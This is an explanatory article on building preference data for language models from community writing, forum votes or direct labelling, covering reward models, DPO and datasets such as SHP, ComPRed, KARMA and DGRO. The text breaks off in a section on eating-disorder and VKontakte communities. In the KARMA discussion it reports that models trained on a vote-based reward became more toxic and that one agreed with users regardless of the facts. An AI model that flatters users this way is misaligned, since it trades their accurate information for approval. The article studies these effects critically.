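# Learning a community's preferences from its own writing or from direct labelling, for training AI models

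## What preference data is and the two ways to get it from a community

Preference data records which answers people judged better than others. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict text from a very large body of writing. After this stage, they can continue almost any text in almost any voice, good or bad. Developers then train them on preference data to choose among those voices.

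Developers sometimes want a model to write in the voice of a particular community, meaning a group of people with shared norms or interests, such as a forum, a profession or a language group. There are two ways to find out what the group prefers. One is to infer it from what members have already written and how other members received it. The other is to ask members to compare or rate answers, which is called direct labelling.

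Suppose a gardening forum with 1,000 members wants an assistant to answer newcomers in the forum's style. A newcomer asks why the lower leaves of a tomato plant have turned yellow. Answer A contains a question about how often the plant is watered and a suggestion to check the roots before buying anything. Answer B gives a brand of fertiliser and the dose. Most members prefer A. The question and the two answers, with A marked as preferred, form one preference pair.

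### How a pair trains a model

The simplest kind of training needs no pairs. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects questions with good answers and adjusts the model to make those answers more probable. If $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to question $x$, training minimises the sum of $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the examples. The forum could use its best-received replies as the good answers, but these would not show the model what makes one answer better than another. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, compared this kind of imitation with learning from pairs. Pairs helped a great deal where quality comes in degrees, as with summaries, and hardly at all where an answer is simply right or wrong, as with code that either passes its tests or fails them.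 The quality of gardening advice is also mostly a matter of degree. The researchers attribute the difference in results to imitation forcing a choice between a few excellent examples and many mediocre ones.

To learn from pairs, developers commonly train a reward model, which gives each answer a score $r(x,y)$. The link between scores and judgments is the Bradley–Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

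$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Writing $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the other, training minimises the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, which raises the scores of preferred answers relative to the others. The reward model then scores new answers from the language model, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) shifts the language model towards answers with high scores. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because the reward model is reliable only on answers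 similar to those it learned from.

The formula gives each answer only one score, so the scores can't distinguish a divided community from one whose members all share a mild preference. Suppose 700 of the 1,000 gardeners firmly prefer A and 300 firmly prefer B. The best-fitting gap between the two scores is $\log(7/3)$, about 0.85. The gap would be the same if every gardener were unsure and chose A seven times in ten.

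Direct preference optimization, or DPO, gets rid of the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known result: the ideal outcome of the reinforcement learning step is the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ with each answer's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescaled, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Turned round, this expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities, as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the question. In a comparison of two answers to the same question that term cancels, and the loss becomes

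$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs and $s(y) = \beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ is the score that the model's own probabilities imply for an answer. Each update makes the preferred answer more probable and the other less so, with more weight on pairs that the model currently puts in the wrong order.

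Neither loss has a term for who did the judging or why, so inference and direct labelling differ only in what happens before training. *COMPO* (Kumar, Park and colleagues, 2024) applied both losses to votes on Reddit, a site made up of topic forums called subreddits. Its only change was to put the subreddit's name before the question. *Value Alignment from Unstructured Text* (Padhi, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2024) ran DPO on pairs that a language model had written from a company's conduct guidelines, without any person making a comparison.

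### Preferences, norms, values and opinions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "this agent prefers X to Y", where the agent may be a person or a group. Gardeners who like A more than B have a preference, but calling A good is a different kind of evaluation because it considers A by itself.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* describes a norm as a group's rule about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden. The forum might have a norm against recommending a product before asking about the plant. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives a short definition of values as what people care about; the gardeners may value thrift or the health of the soil. An opinion here means a view about a single matter, such as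 the view that bottled tomato feed is a waste of money. An opinion like this can be false, and a preference for A over B can rest on it, but the preference is not itself a claim about tomatoes.

A member might have picked A because B broke the rule about products, offended the member's thrift, or recommended something the member thinks useless. The pair looks the same in every case, but the assistant should learn to ask questions first in the first case, suggest cheap remedies in the second, and criticise fertiliser in the third. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls preference a "thin" concept for this reason. It argues that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that a model that learns only the resulting ranking is unlikely to extend it to new cases in ways those people would endorse.

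More pairs can help if they are the right ones. Comparing an answer that asks about watering and then names a fertiliser brand with one that does neither would begin to separate the rule about asking first from the dislike of fertiliser. But Edelman and colleagues point out that there are infinitely many possible comparisons, and that choosing the revealing ones already requires some idea of the values. Direct labelling has an advantage in principle, because the forum can write the pair it needs, while the archive may not contain it.

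Unlike votes, text contains members' reasons, so a reply such as "don't buy feed until you've checked the roots" conveys more than a vote does. Edelman and colleagues also criticise storing values as plain text, because a text string doesn't specify what a value is or how one value bears on another, and vague principles then fail in situations their writers did not foresee. They propose a more structured description of values, which they say is still mostly theoretical. Zhi-Xuan contributed to both of these critiques, so they are not independent. The 2024 paper concedes that in narrow settings, such as buying groceries or solving maths homework, people readily weigh one consideration against another, and a single score can represent the result. On the forum, a question about yellow tomato leaves is probably narrow enough for a single score, but a thread about weedkiller may not be.

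Norms cause a further difficulty, because they rest on what people expect of each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) distinguishes a person's own belief about what people ought to do from their belief about what others think people ought to do, and often only the second affects behaviour. In one of its examples, a 1972 study, all the landlords interviewed said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would. Gardeners on a forum could similarly have no objection to brand names but be sure that the other members disapprove. The forum's archive would then show hostility to brands, while a private labelling task would show tolerance. Both results could be accurate because they measure different things, and the forum's members would have to decide which one their assistant should follow.

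### What each method records

The two methods differ in what people judged, who those people were, what question they answered and what they knew about how their judgments would be used. Forum votes are usually classed as inferred preference data because nobody asked the voters for data, but they don't fit that category well, so they have their own column.

| | Inference from text alone | Forum votes | Direct labelling |
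|---|---|---|---|
| What people judge | Nothing; a model or a fixed rule derives the judgment from their writing | Other members' posts | Answers set in front of them, often written by a model |
| Who judges | The researchers' model or rule | Members who read the thread and chose to vote | Members who agreed to take part |
| Question they answer | None | None in words; the site offers a vote button | A set question, usually with instructions |
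| What they know about the use | They wrote for each other | They expect the vote to move a post up or down | They know their judgments will serve as data |

Votes are judgments by real members about real answers, which text alone does not supply. But the members were judging each other's posts, and they voted to sort a page. Each vote also applies to a single post, so it is closer to "good" than to "better than". Researchers derive the comparison later from the posts' vote counts, as in the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which uses Reddit comments. A voter may have rewarded a joke or a familiar name, and Kumar and colleagues note that members generally do not explain their votes.

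Direct labelling removes some of that doubt by fixing the question, but the choice of question then affects the answers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that hired labellers mostly judge whether an answer meets a stated standard, such as helpfulness, rather than giving their own preferences as users. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, a 2022 OpenAI paper, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues told labellers to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The same answer could win under one instruction and lose under the other. The gardening forum would have to make a similar choice before collecting any labels, because a member might well answer "Which answer would you rather get?" differently from "Which answer sounds more like us?"

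### The first large uses

Both sources were in use by early 2022. In December 2021, Askell and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published a method called preference model pretraining. Because human labels were expensive, they first trained a preference model (their name for a reward model) on millions of pairs from public websites, and then on a small set of pairs made for the task.

They drew on three sites. They took 5.8 million training pairs from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They scored each answer by taking the logarithm (base 2) of one plus its upvotes, rounding it, and adding a point if the person who asked had accepted the answer. They took 1.1 million pairs from Reddit, counting the comment with more upvotes as better, and used only subreddits that they believed had the best data, including r/gardening. The other 1.4 million came from Wikipedia edits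 that undid suspected vandalism, with the restored passage counted as better than the vandalised one.

The extra stage clearly improved accuracy in models above roughly a billion parameters when the final task had only 500 pairs, even where that task had little in common with the websites. Marking each item in the pretraining data as good or bad, instead of keeping the order of the pairs, added about 5 percentage points of accuracy at 500 pairs and 2 at 5,000. Askell and colleagues suspect that a model which has learned one ranking must partly unlearn it when the next task ranks things differently, and an experiment with artificial symbols fitted that explanation. If they are right, the models carried over a rough sense of quality from the websites but not the finer ranking.

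They pooled the data from all the communities and did not try to learn the preferences of r/gardening or any other single one. Later work also suggests that models trained on this kind of data learn a general notion of a good answer. *WorldPM* (2025) reports training a separate model on 800,000 pairs from each of several forums and testing each model on general human preferences. The model trained on Stack Exchange did far better than those trained on Reddit or Quora, and training on Stack Exchange's mathematics board alone worked about as well as training on the whole network. This is useful to a developer who wants a generally good assistant, but it may be a problem for the gardening forum, because a model can learn a lot from votes without learning much that is particular to the people who cast them.

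InstructGPT, the family of models that Ouyang and colleagues described in March 2022, relied on hired labellers. OpenAI recruited about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI, and selected them with a screening test. They wrote example answers for supervised fine-tuning and ranked sets of four to nine model answers to the same prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. OpenAI trained the reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts. Labellers preferred the output of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to that of the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters.

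The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. That figure helps interpret any result on pairwise accuracy, which is the share of pairs in which a method picks the answer the judge preferred. Guessing gives 50%. The reward models reached 72% on labellers whose judgments they had trained on and 70% on other labellers, so they predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller would have.

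These contractors did direct labelling in form, but they were not members of any community the model was meant to serve. Most were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. They followed instructions from OpenAI's researchers and worked on prompts from OpenAI's customers. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged this and did not claim that these were the right people to ask. They suggested, as one option, training models that different groups could adapt to their own preferences.

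## Turning votes on comments into preference pairs

Forum members vote on one comment at a time, so a developer has to construct the preference pairs afterwards. Askell and colleagues compared upvotes, but a comment's votes also depend on how many people saw it. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found in *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data* that early replies in a Reddit thread attract more votes and more replies than later ones. A model trained on raw scores would therefore learn what early replies look like as well as what members like.

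### The timing rule

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), published in 2023, corrects for this by using comment times. It includes a pair of comments on the same post only if the later one had the higher score, and it labels that comment as preferred.

A simple model shows why the order matters. If $E$ is the number of people who see a comment and $q$ is the net number of upvotes it gets per viewer, its score is about $qE$. For two comments A and B,

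$$\frac{\text{score}_A}{\text{score}_B} = \frac{q_A}{q_B} \cdot \frac{E_A}{E_B}$$

If A came later than B, fewer people should have seen it, so $E_A/E_B$ is below 1 and a higher score for A must come from a higher $q$. If A came earlier, its higher score could come from a higher $E$, a higher $q$, or both, so we can't be certain which comment has the higher $q$.

Suppose the question about yellow tomato leaves gets three answers on the gardening forum. The answer posted at 08:30 ends the day with a score of 200, the one posted at 09:00 with 40, and the one posted at 11:00 with 90.

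| Comments | Higher score | Did the higher-scoring comment come later? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:30 and 09:00 | 08:30 (200 to 40) | No | No pair |
| 08:30 and 11:00 | 08:30 (200 to 90) | No | No pair |
| 09:00 and 11:00 | 11:00 (90 to 40) | Yes | 11:00 preferred to 09:00 |

The most popular answer yields no pair, although it may well be the best of the three. The preferred comment in SHP is always the later one, so the first comment on a post can only appear as the worse answer and the last can only appear as the better one. Anything late comments tend to share, such as greater length, will therefore correlate with being preferred.

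Gao and colleagues had used a different correction, pairing only replies posted within an hour of each other and requiring a minimum gap in feedback. On the tomato thread, this would keep the pair that prefers the 08:30 answer to the 09:00 answer and drop the other two, so the two corrections would have no pairs in common. The one-hour rule allows a popular early comment to be preferred, but it doesn't correct for a head start of half an hour, which may be a large advantage in a busy thread.

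SHP contains about 385,000 pairs from 18 subreddits, including ones for cooking, car repair and legal advice. The researchers chose large subreddits where members value answers for their helpfulness and the answers have some objective basis. They left out comments by moderators and by the person who asked, and required each comment to have at least one net upvote. A model trained on all 18 subreddits reached a pairwise accuracy of 72–73%, ranging from 65% to 80% across subreddits. The researchers warn that a model trained on one subreddit does poorly on an unrelated one, such as when it moves from cooking to cars. Some of what a model learns from the votes is therefore specific to a subreddit, though this could be knowledge of the topic as much as the members' taste.

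They also found that less data can work better. On the cooking subreddit, they kept only pairs in which the winner had at least twice the loser's score, and no more than five pairs per post. Accuracy then rose on most of the closer comparisons and did not fall noticeably on the others.

In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) tested the timing rule on r/WritingPrompts, where members write short stories in response to a prompt. They trained the same small reward model on sets of pairs built in different ways. Accuracy levelled off at 65% without the timing rule and reached 70% with it, but the model trained with the rule chose the longer story in most cases. The longer story had won about 65% of the pairs left after their other filters, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. A larger model trained on the balanced pairs reached 78% accuracy. Later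 stories may be longer because they took longer to write, in which case the timing rule adds to the bias towards length.

The rise from 65% to 70% is weaker evidence for the rule than it looks, because Fein and colleagues used the same rule to build their test pairs. A model trained on such pairs has an advantage on the test whether or not the rule finds the better story. Their study of new stories is less dependent on the rule. Two OpenAI models wrote stories for 40 prompts, the reward model picked the best and worst for each prompt, and 46 paid participants compared them. Participants chose the story ranked best 57% of the time and the one ranked worst 41% of the time, which is a small margin between stories at opposite ends of the ranking. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), which also uses stories with Reddit votes, cautions that a model may agree with the vote labels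 on a fixed set of stories and still be unreliable on text that another model writes later.

### One model for many subreddits

SHP's creators wanted a general measure of helpfulness, but Kumar and colleagues used the timing rule to study how communities differ. Their dataset, ComPRed, has 1,371,271 training pairs from 187 subreddits in five domains. They chose subreddits that discuss similar topics but differ in values or norms. For instance, members of r/AskHistorians expect detailed answers with sources, while r/history has no such requirement.

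They started from an archive of Reddit collected in April 2023 and kept only direct replies to posts that an automatic classifier identified as questions. They removed anything not in English, adult content, pinned posts and comments, and text with images, links or mentions of Reddit. They also removed pairs in which either comment came from the person who asked or had since changed or disappeared, or in which one comment had more than five times as many sentences as the other. The preferred comment needed at least twice as many upvotes as the other, and no thread could supply more than five pairs. The surviving pair from the tomato thread would pass the vote test, since 90 upvotes is 2.25 times 40.

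The pairs are spread very unevenly across subreddits. More than half come from the 37 subreddits on gender and sexuality. There are 113,874 pairs from r/childfree, 1,950 from r/gardening and 53 from r/transsupport.

Kumar and colleagues tested whether members of different subreddits vote for different qualities by training reward models with and without the subreddit's name in front of the question. If members everywhere voted for the same qualities, adding the name would not improve the reward model. The researchers then used DPO to train language models with and without the name, and called the method with the name ComPO. GPT-4 judged which of two answers would get more upvotes in the subreddit. They also gave the ComPO model the name of a random subreddit from the same domain, and GPT-4 compared the resulting answer with the model's answer under the correct name.

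| Domain | Subreddits | Training pairs | Reward model accuracy, no name | Reward model accuracy, with name | ComPO's win rate over DPO without names | Win rate of wrong name over right name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and sexuality | 37 | 706,981 | 63.3% | 64.5% | 55.0% | 46.1% |
| Politics | 63 | 242,485 | 63.4% | 64.2% | 59.7% | 41.2% |
| Finance | 11 | 232,306 | 65.7% | 66.0% | 56.7% | 47.8% |
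| Science | 71 | 160,854 | 66.1% | 66.2% | 55.6% | 44.2% |
| History | 5 | 28,645 | 64.1% | 65.2% | 62.3% | 43.8% |

Including the subreddit's name adds very little to the reward models' accuracy. The gain in history is about eight of 714 test pairs, which could be chance. The gain in gender and sexuality is about 220 of 18,412 pairs, which is harder to dismiss as chance. Most of the voting patterns these models can predict seem to be common to the subreddits within a domain, or else the question already shows which subreddit it came from.

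Kumar and colleagues found support for the second explanation. They trained a classifier to guess the subreddit from the question, and the subreddit's name helped less where the classifier could guess it easily. The classifier recognised questions from r/gardening almost every time, so the name would probably add little for a gardening forum.

The subreddit's name had more effect on the answers the models wrote. When asked for reliable news sources in r/Conservative, the model without names recommended CNN and *The New York Times*, while ComPO recommended *National Review* and Fox News. The effect appeared only with preference training. In supervised fine-tuning, adding the name left the win rate close to 50% in every domain except history, where it was 55%. In the wrong-subreddit test, answers written under the wrong name won 41–48% of comparisons, which shows that the particular name matters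 but that answers under different names were often about equally suitable.

For a human check, Kumar and colleagues recruited Reddit users through the research platform Prolific, at least three for each of eight subreddits. Across 717 judgments, participants favoured ComPO in 46.5% and DPO without names in 37.1%, and the rest were ties. ComPO's advantage was clearest in r/Conservative (50.6% to 27.6%), and the results for history were mixed. Agreement between participants was modest (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.36, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

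Most of these people were not regular members. Only 13% used the subreddit daily, and newcomers spent five to ten minutes browsing it first. They predicted which answer would get more upvotes rather than saying which they preferred. Both the human and the GPT-4 results are therefore outsiders' forecasts of a community's votes. Kumar and colleagues wanted to ask the communities themselves but could not recruit enough members.

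### Using Reddit scores as a reward

The goal of *KARMA* (Scott and Roberts, 2026) was to teach models to suit their tone to a conversation in any community. Karma is Reddit's name for the points that members earn from votes. The dataset has about 400,000 comments on 80,000 posts from 14,000 communities. That averages fewer than six posts per community, far too few to learn what any one community prefers.

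Scott and Roberts labelled each comment individually instead of forming pairs. A comment counted as rewarding if its score was at least 40% of the score of whatever it replied to. If the tomato question had a score of 150, the cut-off would be 60, so the answers from 08:30 and 11:00 would count as rewarding and the one from 09:00 would not. This method adjusts for audience size but not for posting time, so early comments keep their advantage.

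A reward model with a billion parameters learned to predict the label from the comment and the conversation around it. It was right for 70.8% of the comments in a test set. This is not a pairwise accuracy, so it can't be compared with the figures for SHP and ComPRed. Scott and Roberts then used the model's scores in reinforcement learning on six language models with between 70 million and 8 billion parameters. They ran this training in two versions, one on ordinary chatbot conversations with no Reddit text and the other on Reddit threads.

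The benefits were small. After training on chatbot conversations, all six models got better at recognising humour, but the best score was 0.528, and guessing would score about 0.5 on a balanced test. Five of the six improved at classifying sentiment, and five produced less toxic language. After training on Reddit threads, three models produced more toxic language and three produced less.

Practice on chatbot conversations also lowered all six models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Since those models practised on no Reddit text, Scott and Roberts conclude that the reward itself makes models less accurate. Scores on a test of general knowledge hardly changed, so the models are less likely to have forgotten facts. But Scott and Roberts overstate the result when they call the loss consistent across all conditions, because the three Pythia models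 that practised on Reddit threads scored higher on TruthfulQA in their own results. They also did not repeat the training with a reward from another source, so reinforcement learning itself may have caused part of the loss.

In another experiment, Scott and Roberts gave the reward model the subreddit's name and the time of posting. This made it better at predicting scores but less useful for training language models. A one-billion-parameter Falcon model trained with it produced more toxic language than before any training and agreed with users more often regardless of the facts. Results for a Pythia model of similar size were mixed. Scott and Roberts suggest that the reward model had learned where and when comments score well, which doesn't help a language model write a good reply.

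The subreddit's name helped in ComPO, and the difference from KARMA probably comes from the labels. ComPO compares two comments on the same post, which share a subreddit and an audience, so the name is useful only if it helps a model predict which comment suits that subreddit. KARMA labels each comment separately, so the name can predict the label regardless of what the comment contains. A forum training a model on its votes therefore has good reason to compare comments within a thread.

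### What else affects a vote

The timing rule corrects only for the extra time an earlier comment has to collect votes. It only partly corrects for differences in how many people see each comment, because Reddit ranks comments by their votes. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, note that the site displays only the top 200 comments by default and that most comments never receive a vote. A late comment that gets a few quick upvotes can stay above an older one for the rest of the day. More people may then see the later comment, which breaks the assumption behind the rule.

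Members also see the current score before they vote, and it influences them. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, measured this effect in a randomized experiment on a news site similar to Reddit. According to MIT News, they altered the ratings of 101,281 comments at random over five months. A comment with an artificial positive rating was 32% more likely to get a positive vote from the next person who saw it, and its final rating was 25% higher on average. Artificial negative ratings attracted further negative votes, but also positive votes from people who seemed to be correcting them, and the two effects cancelled out. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the same groups of users voted more favourably, and that the artificial ratings did not seem to bring in a different kind of voter. At least part of the effect was therefore a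 change of opinion.

Herding occurred in discussions of politics, business, and culture and society, but not of economics, IT, general news or "fun". Votes may therefore be closer to independent judgments in some subreddits than in others.

On Reddit, the pattern for comments was the reverse. In 2013 and 2014, Glenski and Weninger used a program to cast one random vote on each of many new posts and comments, and left others alone for comparison. An upvote raised the final score of posts by 11% on average but had no significant average effect on comments. A downvote lowered the final score of comments by 37%. The difference is probably due to ranking. The site in the earlier experiment listed comments by date, so a vote could change readers' opinions but not a comment's position. On Reddit, one early downvote may push a comment in a large thread out of sight.

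If these averages held for two equally good comments and one got an early downvote, herding would make their final scores differ by a factor of about 1.6. SHP would record a preference if the downvoted comment was posted first, but ComPRed would not, because it requires a factor of two. However, Reddit scores are extremely uneven, so the effect in a single thread could be much larger than the average. SHP's documentation warns that its labels may differ from what members would choose if they voted without seeing the score.

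Humour also wins votes. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs of stories and found that the winners often had a surprising twist or a good joke. Those are fair reasons to prefer a story, but a joke about overwatering could also outscore a correct diagnosis of the tomato plant, and the pair would pass the timing rule if the joke was posted later.

Members may also upvote a comment because they agree with it, whatever its quality as an answer. Agreement is much of what a developer wants to capture when training an assistant to express the outlook of r/Conservative, but votes based on agreement are a problem for an assistant meant to give accurate answers. SHP's documentation warns that the preferred comment is not necessarily the more factual one.

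The people who vote on an answer are sometimes not the people it is meant to help. For *LLUMI*, Kim, Ajit and colleagues (2026) trained a model on votes from r/SuicideWatch, a support forum for people in crisis. They paired comments from the top 2% by score with comments from the bottom 15%, without a timing rule. They caution that upvotes may reflect what feels good to bystanders rather than what helps the person in distress.

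Coordinated voters can exploit all of this. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015), a report on the experiment with posts, estimates that only 0.25% of Reddit's daily visitors vote on what they see, so a small group can have a large influence. It also predicts that several artificial votes would cause more herding than one. Glenski and Weninger's program cast about 129,000 votes, and their periodic checks found no sign that Reddit had blocked it or ignored its votes. None of the filters for SHP or ComPRed targets coordinated votes. The timing rule offers no protection, because if a group pushes a late comment above older ones, the rule treats that ranking as a sign of real preference.

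## Inferring preferences from where accepted replies cluster

Building preference pairs from votes requires several scored comments on the same post, but a mailing list or an old message board may have no scores. *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (Gerard and Volkova, 2026) proposes a method of the same name (DGRO) that can work without them. DGRO assumes that the replies a community accepts resemble each other, so a new reply is more likely to suit the community if it is close to many earlier accepted replies. Gerard and Volkova recommend the method for communities where labelling would be expensive or, in their view, ethically fraught.

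### How DGRO makes preference pairs

DGRO compares replies by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts. A program called an encoder computes these lists so that related texts get similar ones. Gerard and Volkova used sentence-transformers' *all-mpnet-base-v2*, which turns a text into 768 numbers and ignores everything after the first 384 word pieces (words or parts of words). Its developers trained it on more than a billion pairs of related texts, including 726 million from Reddit comments, to find a text's true partner among randomly chosen ones. The encoder therefore learned which texts belong together without any information about which ones people liked.

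The method has five steps:

1. Embed the questions and accepted replies in the community's archive.
2. For a given question, find the 150 archived questions with the nearest embeddings and collect the replies to them.
3. Embed the candidate replies to the given question and estimate how densely the collected replies cluster around each one.
4. Rank the candidates by density and form preference pairs, marking the candidate with the higher density as preferred.
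5. Train the language model on these pairs with DPO.

The third step uses a kernel density estimate:

$$\hat p(x \mid h) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in B(h)} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $h$ is the question, $x$ is the candidate's embedding, $B(h)$ is the set of $k$ neighbouring questions, and $x_j$ is the embedding of the reply to neighbour $j$. Each reply contributes 1 if its embedding equals the candidate's and close to 0 if it is far away. The width $\sigma$ sets how quickly the contribution falls with distance. A true probability density would also need a scaling constant, but it doesn't affect which of two candidates ranks higher.

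Suppose an embedding has only one number instead of 768, and the gardening forum has four accepted replies to questions about yellow tomato leaves. Three ask about watering and lie at 0, 0.1 and 0.2. The fourth lies at 0.9 and suggests that the plant has blight, a fungal disease. With a width of 0.2, candidates at 0.15 and 0.7 score as follows.

| Accepted reply | Contribution to the candidate at 0.15 | Contribution to the candidate at 0.7 |
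|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| Mean (density) | 0.67 | 0.17 |

DGRO would mark the candidate at 0.15 as preferred. Even an exact copy of the reply about blight would score only 0.25, because the other three replies are so far away. The copy would lose even if the original reply had the most votes on the forum, since the formula doesn't include votes.

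### The choice of width

Gerard and Volkova set the width with a rule of thumb called the median heuristic. *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic* (2017) defines $\sigma$ as the square root of half the median squared distance between points, though some researchers leave out the halving. For the four tomato replies, the two versions give widths of 0.36 and 0.51, both much larger than 0.2.

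A larger width can change the ranking. A third candidate, at 0.5, is not close to any of the four replies. With a width of 0.2, it scores 0.16, lower than the exact copy of the reply about blight, which scores 0.25. With a width of 0.36, it scores 0.55 and the copy scores 0.32. When $\sigma$ is large, each contribution is approximately $1 - \lVert x - x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2$, so the ranking depends only on how far each candidate is from the average of the collected replies. A candidate halfway between two common kinds of answer can therefore rank first even though no member would write it.

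The median heuristic comes from a different use of kernels, testing whether two samples differ. Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues (2015), in *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs*, point out that such a test can work with a fixed width, whereas density estimation needs a width that shrinks towards zero as the data grow. But *Kernel Density Estimators in Large Dimensions* (2024) describes a range of small widths in which, when the data have many dimensions, a few extreme points determine the estimate and it varies greatly between datasets. With 150 replies in 768 dimensions, the width could be too large to estimate density well or small enough to make the estimate this unstable. Both problems would be less serious if, as Gerard and Volkova assume, replies vary in only a few of those dimensions.

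### The test on seven subreddits

Gerard and Volkova used pairs from SHP to test whether density predicts preferences. They embedded all the comments in the training data, hid the labels, and checked how often the higher-density comment in a test pair was the one labelled as preferred.

They compared this local density with three alternatives. Global density uses 1,000 random replies from the subreddit, regardless of the question. The nearest-neighbour baseline finds the 150 most similar questions and copies the most common label among their pairs. The supervised model is a reward model that SHP's creators trained on the labels.

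| Subreddit | Test pairs | Nearest neighbours | Global density | Local density | Supervised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/AskHR | 395 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| r/AskBaking | 1,544 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| r/AskCulinary | 2,563 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| r/AskHistorians | 164 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| r/changemyview | 1,836 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| r/AskSocialScience | 188 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
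| r/AskScienceFiction | 1,987 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

Local density has an average pairwise accuracy of 0.64, compared with 0.72 for the supervised model. It therefore achieves, without any labels, about two-thirds of the supervised model's improvement over random guessing. The share varies from about a third in r/AskCulinary to nine-tenths in r/AskHistorians, though the r/AskHistorians figure comes from only 164 pairs. For a test that small, sampling error is about 7 percentage points either way, and Gerard and Volkova report a margin of only 3.

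Swapping the encoder for either of two others changed accuracy by at most 2 points. The neighbouring questions matter most in r/AskScienceFiction, where global density does no better than guessing. They hardly matter in r/AskHR, where 50 training pairs were enough to reach 95% of the best accuracy. With so few pairs, a search for 150 neighbours returns all of them.

Gerard and Volkova conclude from the poor nearest-neighbour results that finding similar questions is not enough, and that the useful information is in the distribution of the replies. The baseline is too weak to support this conclusion. According to Stanford's documentation, the label only records whether the first or second comment in a pair was preferred, and the researchers randomised the order. Copying the neighbours' most common label is therefore close to guessing at random, however informative the neighbours' replies are.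 A fairer baseline would choose the candidate closest to any single neighbouring reply.

Accuracy was higher where one comment had many times the other's score. Gerard and Volkova grouped pairs by the ratio of the two scores, which they call agreement strength, and found a rank correlation of 0.48 between this ratio and accuracy across all subreddits (1 would mean that accuracy always rises with the ratio). Within single subreddits the correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.90. It was statistically significant in four of the seven, although the caption to their table gives five. They argue that a fixed bias in the density estimate could not produce this pattern. But labels are less reliable when two scores are close, so any measure related to votes should do better as the gap widens, including one that just favours long comments.

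Length is a serious alternative explanation for local density's accuracy. The longer story won about 65% of Fein and colleagues' pairs from r/WritingPrompts, which is close to local density's average accuracy here. The subreddits are different, so the match may be a coincidence. Reporting how often the longer comment wins in each of the seven subreddits would help settle this.

The labels are votes, though Gerard and Volkova describe them as human preferences, and even the losing comment in every pair had more upvotes than downvotes. The test therefore shows that density can help predict which of two accepted comments is more popular, but not whether it can separate accepted replies from those a community rejects, which is what the theory behind DGRO is about.

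### Training on density instead of votes

Gerard and Volkova next used density to rank replies from SHP's training data and trained Pythia-2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters, on the resulting pairs. They measured how often the model assigned the higher average log-probability per word piece to the preferred comment in a test pair. Averaging keeps short comments from scoring higher merely because they contain fewer words.

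They report DGRO's accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy the same model reached after DPO on the vote labels, and conclude that DGRO recovers a substantial part of it. This scale makes weak results look strong. If the model trained on votes were right 60% of the time, random guessing, which is right 50% of the time, would score 83%. Four other models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, were within 0.6 percentage points of Pythia's accuracy.

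### Eating-disorder forums and VKontakte

The main application was to communities without preference labels. Three were eating-disorder support communities, on Reddit, Twitter and specialist forums. Clinical experts helped select the data, and an ethics board approved the work. The fourth was a set of communities on VKontakte, a Russian-language social network, where members collect and discuss documentation of an ongoing conflict. The acceptance signals included upvotes and comment depth on Reddit, replies and retweets on Twitter, and likes and reposts on VKontakte.

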